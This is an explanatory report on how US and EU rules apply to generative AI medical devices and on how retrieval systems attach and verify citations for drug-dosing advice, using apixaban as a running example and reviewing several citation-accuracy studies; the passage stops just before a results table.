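Software that counts as a medical device has to follow the device rules, and the FDA is still working out how to apply those to generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce new text or images. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for companies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

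The paper rates risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting alone, and one for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. An app that told a patient to change an apixaban dose would presumably rank high too.

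Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether software for patients is riskier because they may be less able to judge its output, and raises a similar question about generalists using software in place of specialists. The FDA links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision support. A trace that is adequate for a cardiologist might therefore be inadequate for a general practitioner, and a developer who wants to sell to both would have to test it with both.

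The paper also proposes ten groups of tests for devices before clinical use. Several would bear on the apixaban case:

- calculating doses from weight and kidney function
- giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases the question
- expressing uncertainty, with false confidence about outdated information counted as a safety failure

As Innolitics lists them, none of the ten groups specifically tests whether a stated reason or source influenced the output. Rephrasing the question checks whether the answer is stable, so a model that always halves the dose for old people would pass, whatever reason it stated.

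### Monitoring after sale

The FDA paper discusses three ways to monitor a device in use. Developers could repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Clinician review would require someone to keep the inputs and outputs, so a developer that might have to arrange it should plan its audit log early.

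The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale covers one model version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest, since its clients would pay less before they had any revenue. The argument has some force for language models, because vendors can update them at any time. But monitoring finds an error only after patients have received the advice, and it may miss a wrong dose that doctors already tend to prescribe.

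In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, doubts that the exchange will happen easily. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. Some of the monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers.

Another proposal addresses device makers' lack of information about the models they buy. A model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file, which device makers could refer to with permission. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available. This would help the regulator, but a doctor or a hospital investigator would not see the file. The paper acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive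 to disclose this information.

### How the commenters divided

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Commenters disagree about who should be responsible for the software. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for its safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate it. An earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices produced a similar split. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules.

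The providers have a good case when the trace is poor, because a doctor who can't see the inputs or open the sources has little chance of catching an error. Their case is weaker when the screen plainly shows that the creatinine result is from last year and the doctor prescribes without ordering a new one.

Business groups were more concerned about where the FDA sets the boundaries between risk levels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies would rate similar products the same way. It also opposes presuming that software is riskier because a patient uses it, and argues that the rating should depend on what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. A tool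 that collects information for the next appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

That distinction is reasonable, but it does not remove the FDA's concern. A patient who decides alone whether to halve the apixaban dose has no qualified reviewer and is the person least able to use a citation to the drug label.

### Certification rules for health record software

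Separate US rules apply to electronic health record systems whose developers seek federal certification. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems for some Medicare programmes. A 2024 US health department rule on "decision support interventions" (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)) requires certified systems to give users access to "source attributes", which are standard facts about where a decision-support tool came from.

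For tools based on published evidence, the attributes include a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release and revision dates. For predictive tools, which derive relationships from training data, the rule lists 31 attributes. They cover matters such as:

- the intended use, and uses that the developer warns against
- the training data and the input features
- validation and measures of performance
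- plans for maintenance and updates

The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include a language model that recommends a dose. The full disclosure duty covers only tools that the record developer supplies, so it would not cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in a separate browser window.

These attributes describe a tool as a whole. A doctor could learn from them that the developer never tested the apixaban model on people over 80, but not which passage the model retrieved for a particular patient or why it recommended 2.5 mg.

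In December 2025 the department proposed removing the "model card" requirements from this rule as part of a wider reduction in certification duties. The proposal did not itself repeal them, so a developer should check the current Code and any final rule before building the list or dropping it. Even if the requirements are removed, a hospital can ask for the same facts in its contract.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

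The European Union puts more of these duties into law. Under its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment under device law. Software that recommends drug doses to doctors will often fall into this group. Four duties matter most for tracing:

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
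- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, including measures that help overseers stay aware of automation bias.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

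Keeping logs for six months would cover the patient who bleeds after three months. It might not cover a complaint made a year later, so a hospital has good reason to keep its logs longer if privacy law allows.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed changes to device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date and scope.

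Article 86 of the Act also contains a right to explanation, but only for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based on systems in a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so the 84-year-old would probably have no right under this article to an explanation of the apixaban dose. A patient whom a hospital had triaged with AI might have one. The hospital would then have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which it could do without knowing how the model computed its output.

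## Retrieving evidence and attaching citations

A model that searches before answering doesn't have to write PMIDs from memory, but the search has several steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a faulty citation that looks normal to the doctor. Suppose a hospital builds such a system to advise on apixaban doses.

### Choosing and dating the collection

The hospital first has to decide what the system can search. The current drug label is enough for the 84-year-old's dose. Harder questions, such as whether to give an anticoagulant to a patient who keeps falling, also require guidelines and trial reports.

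PubMed abstracts are free and easy to collect, but they are a poor source for a dosing tool. Ahmed and colleagues built a system largely from abstracts, and treatment details such as doses made up the largest share of the facts missing from it (30%), because only the full articles contained them.

Each document needs a date, a version and a status. A search program ranks text by how closely it matches the question, and a superseded guideline can match as well as the current one. If the hospital loads a new revision of the label and leaves the old one in place, the system may cite either. PubMed also marks the records of retracted articles, but a copy that the hospital made before the retraction lacks the mark. The model could then cite the article for a claim that the article does support, and the doctor would learn of the retraction only by opening the current PubMed record. A nightly check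 of the stored PMIDs against PubMed would catch most of these cases.

The collection should also record what kind of study each document reports. In a list of numbered references, a large randomised trial such as ARISTOTLE looks no different from a report on three patients. A model could cite Gouda and colleagues' large study of health records as proof that wrongly reduced doses of apixaban cause deaths, which the study can't establish. Labelling the citation "observational study" would at least warn the reader.

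### Splitting documents into passages

The software then cuts each document into passages, since a doctor checking a citation to a whole drug label would have a lot to read. Shorter passages are quicker to check but easier to misread. Of the studies surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% single sentences.

For one of their comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues cut text into pieces of 500 characters (roughly 80 words), each overlapping the next by 80 characters (about a dozen words). The apixaban rule might fit into one piece, but a cut in the wrong place could separate "2.5 mg twice daily" from the three criteria, or from the heading showing which condition the dose is for.

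Even when the label is split cleanly into passages, the dosing passage leaves out the exclusions, because the label covers interacting drugs and prosthetic heart valves in other sections. The model could cite the dosing passage correctly and still give dangerous advice to a patient who takes ketoconazole. It helps to split documents at section boundaries and keep the title and headings attached to every passage. For a drug with known exclusions, the hospital can also link the passages so that the system always retrieves the interactions along with the dose. Someone has to make these links by hand, which is feasible for a tool that covers a few dozen drugs.

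### Searching by words and by meaning

Word search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain, with extra weight for rare words. It reliably finds passages that contain "apixaban" or "creatinine", but it can miss a passage that refers to apixaban only by its brand name, Eliquis.

Meaning search turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same with the question and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. It can connect "blood thinner" with "anticoagulant", but it can also rank a passage on the dose after hip replacement very near one on the dose for atrial fibrillation, because both passages are about the same drug and the same number of milligrams.

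Many systems combine the two. Besrour, He and colleagues (2025), in *RAGentA*, used a weighted sum:

combined score = α × word score + (1 − α) × meaning score

They set α to 0.35, which gives meaning somewhat more weight than word matches, and tested the search on 500 machine-generated questions about ordinary web pages. The first 20 results contained 50.2% of the relevant documents with word search, 49.2% with meaning search and 56.5% with both. Even the combined search missed over two-fifths of the relevant documents. A collection of drug labels is much smaller and tidier than the web, so the hospital's search should find a larger share. The hospital still needs to measure this, because a model that doesn't receive the dosing section may answer from memory and cite whatever it did receive. For a narrow tool, a simple safeguard is to refuse to give a dose unless the search has returned the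 dosing section for that drug and condition.

### Deciding which passages the model sees

A second program, called a reranker, can compare the question with each candidate passage more carefully and reorder the list. In the system by Besrour and colleagues, a language model judges whether each document is relevant, and the software computes

relevance = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

It keeps every document that scores above the average minus half a standard deviation. This threshold adapts to each question, but because it is relative to the other results, most documents will still pass even if all 20 are irrelevant.

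Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tested the choice of passages on hospital notes, as an entry in a competition on answering patients' questions. Clinicians had marked which sentences in each note were essential to the answer. On the 20 development cases, the results were:

| Sentences kept | Share of kept sentences that were essential | Share of essential sentences found |
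|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 53% | 32% |
| Top 10 | 43% | 71% |
| Top 20 | 35% | 89% |
| All (up to 54) | 33% | 100% |
| Top 20, reranked to 10 | 38% | 67–68% |

Both rerankers did slightly worse than taking the first 10 results. Twenty cases are too few to rule out reranking, but the result is a good reason to test a general-purpose reranker on medical text before relying on it. For dosing, it makes sense to keep more passages, because missing an exclusion is much worse than reading an extra paragraph.

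Most of the evidence was lost after the search, when the model wrote its answer. The search had found 89% of the essential sentences, but the better of the two models tested cited only 28% when given the top 20 sentences. The two figures average over cases differently, but that can't explain a gap this large. Some of the loss occurred because the answers had to be short. A designer who sees missing citations should therefore check what the search returned before trying to improve it.

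### Four ways to attach a citation

The last step is to connect statements to sources. The methods differ in what they guarantee by construction, before anyone has tested the output:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory, then search for sources | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim; it can't have shaped the answer |
| Retrieve passages, answer, then match sentences to passages | The source exists, and the model had it in the prompt if the matching is limited to retrieved passages | Whether it supports the claim or shaped it |
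| Retrieve passages and cite them while writing | The same, once software has checked each citation against the retrieved list | Whether the passage supports the claim or shaped it |
| Select quotations, then write only from them | The quoted words are in the source, once software has checked them, and the writer saw no other document | Whether the quotations omit a condition, and whether the model also used its memory |

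Wallat and colleagues call the first two methods unfaithful by design, because a separate step adds the citation without any record of what the model used. With the second method, the label may well have shaped the answer, but the match isn't evidence that it did. Matching by similarity also has trouble with medical rules. For example, "reduce the dose if the patient meets two criteria" and "reduce the dose if the patient meets one criterion" are nearly the same sentence, but only one is in the label.

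To cite while writing, the model needs a marker on each passage in the prompt, such as [3], which it repeats after the relevant statement. Of the first three methods, this is the most likely to produce a faithful citation, but Wallat and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees one. The model also determines where the markers go. In their example, the question is how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer has citations for the title and for the fact that it is a novel, but none for the length of the coma, three months. An apixaban answer could similarly cite a source for the patient's age, which the doctor typed in, and none for the dose. The hospital can set its software to reject any answer in which the sentence with the dose has no citation.

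Quotations are the quickest for a doctor to check, because the supporting words are already on the screen. A program can also verify them by searching the source for the same string of characters. But the model may leave out a sentence that matters. A word-for-word quotation of the 2.5 mg dose would pass the program's check even if it omitted the criteria that follow the dose in the source.

### Citing the patient's own record

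The apixaban recommendation depends on the label for the rule and on the patient's chart for the age, weight and creatinine. A citation to the chart should link to the dated entry, but that entry shows only what someone recorded. The recorded weight, for example, may be wrong because the scale was wrong. Neither source contains the conclusion that this patient meets two of the three criteria, so the doctor has to check that step directly, which is easy here because it only involves counting.

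Most tests of citation use published literature. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe one they built from patient records, called ArchEHR-QA. They took real questions from a public health forum and matched them with similar cases in a database of anonymised hospital notes. The matching took some work because patients and doctors use different words, such as "pelvic" and "inferior perineal". Clinicians labelled each sentence in the notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and wrote a 75-word answer to each question. The labels involve some judgement; clinicians kept 77% of them in the first round of review.

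The dataset has 134 cases. In one, a relative asks why doctors performed an emergency repair of a man's aorta. Two sentences in the note are essential (the aorta had ruptured, and surgeons repaired it with a graft) and a third, which mentions two cardiac arrests, is supplementary. A model's answer cited all three. The main score counts only essential sentences as correct, so the calculation is:

- precision = 2 essential sentences cited ÷ 3 cited = 0.67
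- recall = 2 essential sentences cited ÷ 2 essential = 1
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.8

That score is good, but the answer contains a mistake. It gives the purpose of the operation as saving the man's life after two cardiac arrests "during the operation", but arrests during the operation can't have been the reason for starting it. The mistake doesn't affect the score, which is based only on how the set of cited sentences compares with the clinicians' set, not on what the model wrote next to each citation.

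Soni and Demner-Fushman compared three ways to produce answers with citations on 100 test cases. In the first, the model wrote the answer and citations together. In the second, it wrote the answer, then added citations in response to a second prompt. In the third, a program selected the sentences most similar to the question, and the model wrote only from those. Adding citations after the answer did best with all three models, with a top F1 of 51.8%, and selecting the sentences first did worst.

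The method with the weakest guarantee that the cited sentences influenced the answer got the best citation score, but the score measures only whether the model cited the right sentences, not whether it used them. A model probably finds more of the relevant sentences when a separate prompt asks only for citations than when it is also composing an answer. The poor result for selecting evidence first may be due more to the crude similarity measure used for selection than to the order, and a good selector could well do better.

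Chouhan and Gertz found the opposite on the same kind of case. With all the sentences in the prompt, citing while writing scored 36% and matching afterwards scored 27%. But their matching step used a similarity formula, whereas Soni and Demner-Fushman used a language model, so the quality of the matcher seems to matter more than when it runs.

The 2026 competition tests these skills separately. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes 167 cases and four tasks: restating the patient's question, finding the supporting sentences, writing an answer, and linking each sentence of a clinician's answer to the note. Because the model doesn't write the answer in the last task, its score there reflects only how well it finds support. For the second task, *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) says systems should select the minimal set of sentences, a requirement that penalises systems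 that cite everything to be safe.

### How clinical tools show their sources

OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, puts numbered references in its answers. Schreieder and colleagues found the same in-line style in 62% of the studies they surveyed. Numbered references are convenient, but they look the same whichever method produced them, so a hospital buying such a tool has to ask the vendor when the citations are attached and what the software checks.

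*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which helps doctors diagnose rare diseases and shows more of how it reached its suggestions. It is an agentic system, meaning that a language model decides which searches and tools to run and in what order. A central model receives the patient's symptoms, and genetic data if available. It uses specialised programs to search articles, guidelines and earlier cases, and then proposes some diagnoses. It searches again for evidence for or against each one, and starts over if it rejects them all. The doctor gets a ranked list of diseases, with a chain of reasoning for each and links to the evidence for each step.

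In that chain, a source from the first search may have suggested the diagnosis. The second search came after the model had proposed the disease, so its sources can't have suggested it, though they may have kept it on the list. The doctor would benefit from knowing which search found each source, particularly if the second found only weak support.

Ten physicians reviewed 180 cases, and Zhao and colleagues present the resulting 95.4% agreement as confirmation that the reasoning is valid and traceable. Ahmed and colleagues describe the figure more narrowly, as the accuracy of the references. They add that the DeepRare team reported some plausible web addresses that didn't exist and some references that were irrelevant because the diagnosis was wrong. A model with a search tool can therefore still invent addresses, so software has to compare each address with the search results.

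DeepRare's first-ranked diagnosis was correct in 57% of cases on average across the test sets, compared with 33% for the next best system. If the 180 reviewed cases were typical, many had a wrong first-ranked diagnosis with accurate references. A doctor could mistake accurate references for a sign that the diagnosis is right.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that live searching also makes it hard to retrieve the same evidence again, because the same question can return different documents a month later. Storing the retrieved text with each answer would solve this.

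### A graph with a source for every fact

Ahmed and colleagues took a different approach and did most of the work before anyone asked a question. Their system, HEG-TKG, stores medical facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a relation between two things, such as a disease and a symptom. It is a temporal graph because some links also have a time. For example, one records that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk at about 9 to 13. The graph covers the six nerve and muscle diseases from the team's citation tests. They built it as follows:

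1. The first author wrote scripts to extract basic facts from curated references, including GeneReviews and OMIM, which are both guides to genetic diseases.
2. The team searched PubMed for abstracts on the six diseases and used a language model to discard those without useful content.
3. Two language models separately extracted facts from each remaining abstract, with a quotation to support each one.
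4. Software mapped different names for the same thing to one standard term, fixed common errors (such as a link that ran from the treatment to the disease) and converted phrases like "late teens" into age ranges.
5. It merged duplicate facts, kept all their PMIDs and gave each fact a tier.

The result has 6,316 links from 987 PubMed articles. Gold, the top tier, is for facts from the curated references, including those that an abstract confirms. Silver requires two models or two articles to agree. The remaining 86% of the links are Bronze.

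When a doctor asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant links and pastes them into the prompt with their PMIDs and tiers. The model then cites them as it writes its answer.

The tiers only partly address the problem of weak evidence looking as good as strong evidence, because they mostly measure agreement. A fact that two models extract from a single small case report gets Silver, while a finding that only one model extracts from a large randomised trial gets Bronze if no other article repeats it. The supplement describes the tiers as confidence in how the graph was built, which is fair. But the system's output also translates them into GRADE, a standard scale for the certainty of medical evidence, with Gold as high, Silver as moderate and Bronze as low. A doctor who knows GRADE would assume that someone had assessed the studies' quality.

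In the published pseudocode, the software also discards any extracted fact that contradicts a curated one. This protects the graph from bad abstracts, but it would also exclude a new trial's findings if they contradicted a curated fact from an outdated guideline.

Breaking text into separate facts can cut off conditions, just as splitting it into passages can. For example, a similar graph for apixaban might contain the link "age 80 or over → reduced dose", extracted from the label. This link omits the two-of-three rule and implies that every patient aged 80 or over should get half the dose. A careful reader could spot the omission in the stored quotation, but the model might use the link as it stands.

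### Was the comparison fair to plain text?

To test whether the graph helped, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer their 36 clinical scenarios in three ways: from memory, with passages of text, and with facts from the graph. The text came from the same kinds of sources as the graph.

| | Memory only | Text passages | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the prompt | None | 10 passages | Facts with PMIDs and tiers |
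| Identifiers to copy | None | None | PMIDs |
| Instruction about sources | None | Name the source where possible, such as GeneReviews | Keep the exact PMID tags |
| Expected clinical points covered | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Claims with a PMID | 0% | 0% | 37% |

The differences in coverage are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion from the last row, that "traceability requires graph structure, not just document access". The team removed the citation details from the text passages, so the model had no PMIDs to copy, and the prompt called only for source names. Even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have scored zero. The supplement prints different instructions for each version, although the methods section describes the prompts as identical except for the evidence.

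The experiment does show that a model will copy PMIDs if it has them and a prompt tells it to keep them. The hospital could easily achieve this without a graph by putting the PMID or the label's section number at the top of every passage and giving the same instruction. A fourth version of the test, with text labelled this way, would show what the graph adds. It might add quite a lot, since it combines facts from many articles and the team left the text search on default settings.

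The paper's summary measure has a related problem. It defines a "Provenance Gap" for each scenario:

gap = max(coverage − share of claims with a PMID × citation reliability, 0)

A lower gap is better, and an answer can lower its gap by covering fewer of the expected points. The text version has a smaller average gap than the memory version (0.69 against 0.74) only because it left out more of these points. In one scenario, the graph version had a perfect gap of 0 while covering 38% of them.

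The neurologists' ratings are better evidence for the system. Each of the three gave the graph answers an average verifiability score between 3.69 and 4.00 out of 5, which was 0.67 to 1.65 points higher than their score for the answers from memory. They didn't rate the text version, so their ratings don't show whether the graph was necessary either.

### From 37% to 100%

Ahmed and colleagues report the system's verifiability as 100%, although only 37% of the claims in the graph version had a PMID beside them. They argue that a doctor can trace any claim because the model wrote every answer from facts with PMIDs and the system stores the full list.

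The prompts contradict this, because they both allow and instruct the model to add its own clinical expertise and to mark these additions with words such as "Clinically". Some of the uncited claims therefore came from the model's memory by design, so the stored list can't be their source. According to the supplement, the model can also produce points that aren't in the graph.

Even when an uncited claim did come from the graph, the doctor would have to find it among the stored facts, which averaged 181 per scenario and came from about 199 articles. Nor does a fact's presence in the prompt show that the model used it. In a separate test, the model mostly ignored false facts that the team had planted in its evidence. The 100% is best read as meaning that the system keeps a record of everything it gave the model. That record would be useful to an investigator, but a doctor in a clinic can trace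 only the 37%.

### The 200-claim audit

A PMID beside a claim is useful only if the article supports it. Ahmed and colleagues checked this by drawing 200 pairs of a claim and its cited article from the graph answers, with no more than five pairs for any one article. GPT-4.1, the model that had written the answers, compared each claim with the article's abstract. It looked for entailment, the relation in which a claim follows from a text, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

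| Verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract entails the claim | 106 | 53% |
| The abstract neither entails nor contradicts it | 92 | 46% |
| The abstract contradicts it | 2 | 1% |

The paper's abstract reports this as 99% "claim-support agreement" by adding the first two groups together, which counts articles that don't mention a claim as supporting it. If support means that the source states or implies the claim, the audit confirmed it for 53%.

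The true figure is probably higher, because the judge saw only abstracts. A guideline's abstract often lists the topics covered but not the recommendations. This helps explain why the judge found entailment for 67% of the pairs in the Bronze tier, 36% in Silver and none of the seven in Gold. Five of those seven cited the same guideline for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Someone would have to read the full articles to find out how many of the 92 unclear pairs were sound.

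One of the neurologists had separately noticed two irrelevant articles among the citations. They appeared seven times in the audit, and the judge put all seven in the middle group, so they count towards the 99%. In one of the two contradictions, the claim gave the frequency of an antibody as about 6%, but the cited abstract gave 4.2%. In the other, the claim was correct for Guillain-Barré syndrome but cited an article about a similar disease with a slower onset.

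If the sample were typical of all the cited claims, about one claim in five (53% of 37%) would have a PMID whose abstract clearly supports it. This estimate is rough because the team balanced the sample across diseases and tiers.

One of the irrelevant articles is about myasthenia gravis in the eye muscles, and an answer cited it as Gold evidence on the outlook for Guillain-Barré syndrome. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a retrieval error, but the model may have copied the citation from the system's prompts, which use the same PMID, also marked Gold, as their sample citation. The article passed the team's automatic check because it is real and about a neuromuscular disease. A stricter check would accept a PMID only if it came with a fact retrieved for that question, and only for the claim that fact concerns.

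## Checking that the cited source supports the statement

A system that copies its PMIDs and section numbers from search results should rarely cite an article that doesn't exist, but it can still cite a real article for a statement it doesn't support. The hospital needs to know how often this happens before doctors start relying on the citations.

### The check in order

The steps are the same for a person and for a program:

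1. Split the answer into statements that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Confirm that each cited source exists and matches its reference.
3. Find the passage that bears on the statement.
4. Judge how much of the statement the passage supports.
5. Check that the passage applies to this patient and is still current.

Splitting an answer into separate claims matters because one sentence often needs several sources. For example, the sentence "Because the patient is 84 and weighs 57 kg, the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily, which also reduces bleeding" contains two facts from the chart, a rule from the label and a claim about bleeding that needs its own evidence. Someone who checks the sentence as a whole may find the dose in the label and accept the rest unchecked. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that existing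 retrieval systems lack a way to validate, trace and correct each claim in a long answer.

Splitting can also create errors. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several findings. Their software extracted the statement that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which that scan cannot show. A careless split could also drop the criteria for the 2.5 mg dose, leaving a statement that the label doesn't support.

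If the answer includes a quotation, software can do the third step by searching the source for the same words. Most programs need to tolerate some differences in capitalization and dashes. Accepting an ellipsis is riskier because the missing words may be the two criteria.

The fourth step needs more than a yes or no. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* proposes six grades, shown here with apixaban examples:

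| Grade | Statement that cites the label's dosing section |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily |
| Supported with qualification | Patients of 80 or over take 2.5 mg (only if they meet another criterion) |
| Extrapolatory | An 84-year-old who keeps falling should take 2.5 mg |
| Contradicted | A patient must meet all three criteria to take 2.5 mg |
| Not addressed | Apixaban costs less than warfarin |
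| Source unavailable | Any statement, if the link opens an error page |

A broken link doesn't prove that the model invented the source, so the last grade is a reason to check further. The middle grades need separate counts because merging them with the top grade can greatly change a result. When Ahmed and colleagues merged them, the figure rose from 53% to 99%.

The fifth step is the easiest to forget. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A list of citations often shows only that the sources exist. For example, a model could tell the doctor that patients on reduced-dose apixaban had a higher death rate, citing Gouda and colleagues. They did find this, but in patients who did not qualify for the reduced dose. The 84-year-old does qualify, so the study is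 no reason to prescribe 5 mg.

### Checking that the source exists

The easiest test is whether a cited source exists, and tools that can search for sources now do well on it. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers, about 33 per prompt. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

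Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. Even if all 4,979 articles exist, many of them could fail to support the sentences that cite them.

A smaller comparison shows that searching can help systems give references that can be verified. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers looked up every reference that five systems gave on a surgical condition in boys. They could verify all 47 from OpenEvidence, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabrications, mainly because 34 of its 40 references were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up.

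References can all exist and still rarely support the claims they accompany. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions, then used their own small model to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited article. When the models were told to cite PMIDs, every PMID led to an article, but the articles failed to support 86% of GPT-5's claims and 96% of GPT-4o's. With three common journal styles, only 61% to 83% of references matched an article, but roughly half of the claims with matching references had at least partial support. A hospital that checked only whether references exist would therefore have chosen PMIDs, even though they gave the least support of these formats.

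### Four measures of support

Support has several measures, and they can give very different scores for the same answer:

- statement-level support = statements that at least one source in the answer supports ÷ all statements
- response-level support = answers in which every statement has support ÷ all answers
- citation precision = citations that support the statement they are attached to ÷ all citations
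- citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Precision and recall mean something different here than in the ArchEHR-QA competition, which compares the model's citations with a list that clinicians made. Studies also differ in whether a citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision.

Consider an answer with four statements and five citations:

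| Statement | Citation | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily | Label, dosing section | Yes |
| Patients who meet two of three criteria take 2.5 mg | Label, dosing section | Yes |
| | Label, passage on hip replacement | No |
| The ARISTOTLE trial used the same test | Label, dosing section | No |
| About 5% of the trial's apixaban group got the lower dose | Trial paper | Yes |

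Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. Recall is 75% because the third statement has the wrong citation. Statement-level support is still 100%, and the answer counts as fully supported, because the trial paper cited for the last statement also backs the third. But a doctor who clicked on the third citation would find nothing about the trial.

The first two measures therefore give little weight to where the citations go. They are useful for checking whether the evidence is somewhere in the answer's sources. For a display that puts a citation number after each sentence, precision and recall are closer to what the doctor will experience.

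### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this check with a program called SourceCheckup. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

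An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and 1,200 questions and describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page, the tested model answered with a list of sources, and GPT-4 split the answer into statements. A doctor checked 330 of these statements and found all of them in the original answers, along with six that GPT-4 had missed. Software then downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source because the team could not reliably tell which source belonged to which statement.

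Search made the citations much more reliable. When GPT-4 could search, 99% of the web addresses it gave worked, and only 4% of the working pages supported nothing in the answer. For the four models without search, 41% to 69% of the addresses worked, and 44% to 68% of the working pages supported nothing in the answer.

### Do unsupported statements cluster?

Even when most statements are supported, many answers can contain at least one that isn't. If an answer has seven statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

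In practice, unsupported statements are concentrated in some of the answers. In the 2024 data, GPT-4 with search averaged 6.2 statements per answer, and 69% of its statements had support. If failures were independent, only about 10% of answers would be fully supported (0.694 to the power of 6.2), but the actual figure was 54%. The 2025 figures for GPT-4o have the same pattern.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, so all the statements in those answers failed together. If those answers were of typical length, about 87% of statements in the rest had support. If each of those statements had support independently of the others, about 33% of all answers would have full support, which is still well below 54%. The type of question also mattered. Nearly 80% of answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages had full support, against about 30% for questions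 from a Reddit forum where patients consult doctors.

Bad citations tend to cluster in the same answer, so a doctor who finds one has reason to distrust that answer's other citations. For the same reason, a hospital testing a system will get a more reliable estimate of how often citations fail by checking one statement in each of 200 answers than by checking ten in each of 20.

### Models from 2026 that quote their sources

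The models tested in SourceCheckup are now old. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested fourteen newer ones on 222 questions drawn from four US guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim. Software checked that the quotations were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims.

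This table gives the results for seven of the models, as shares of all their claims:

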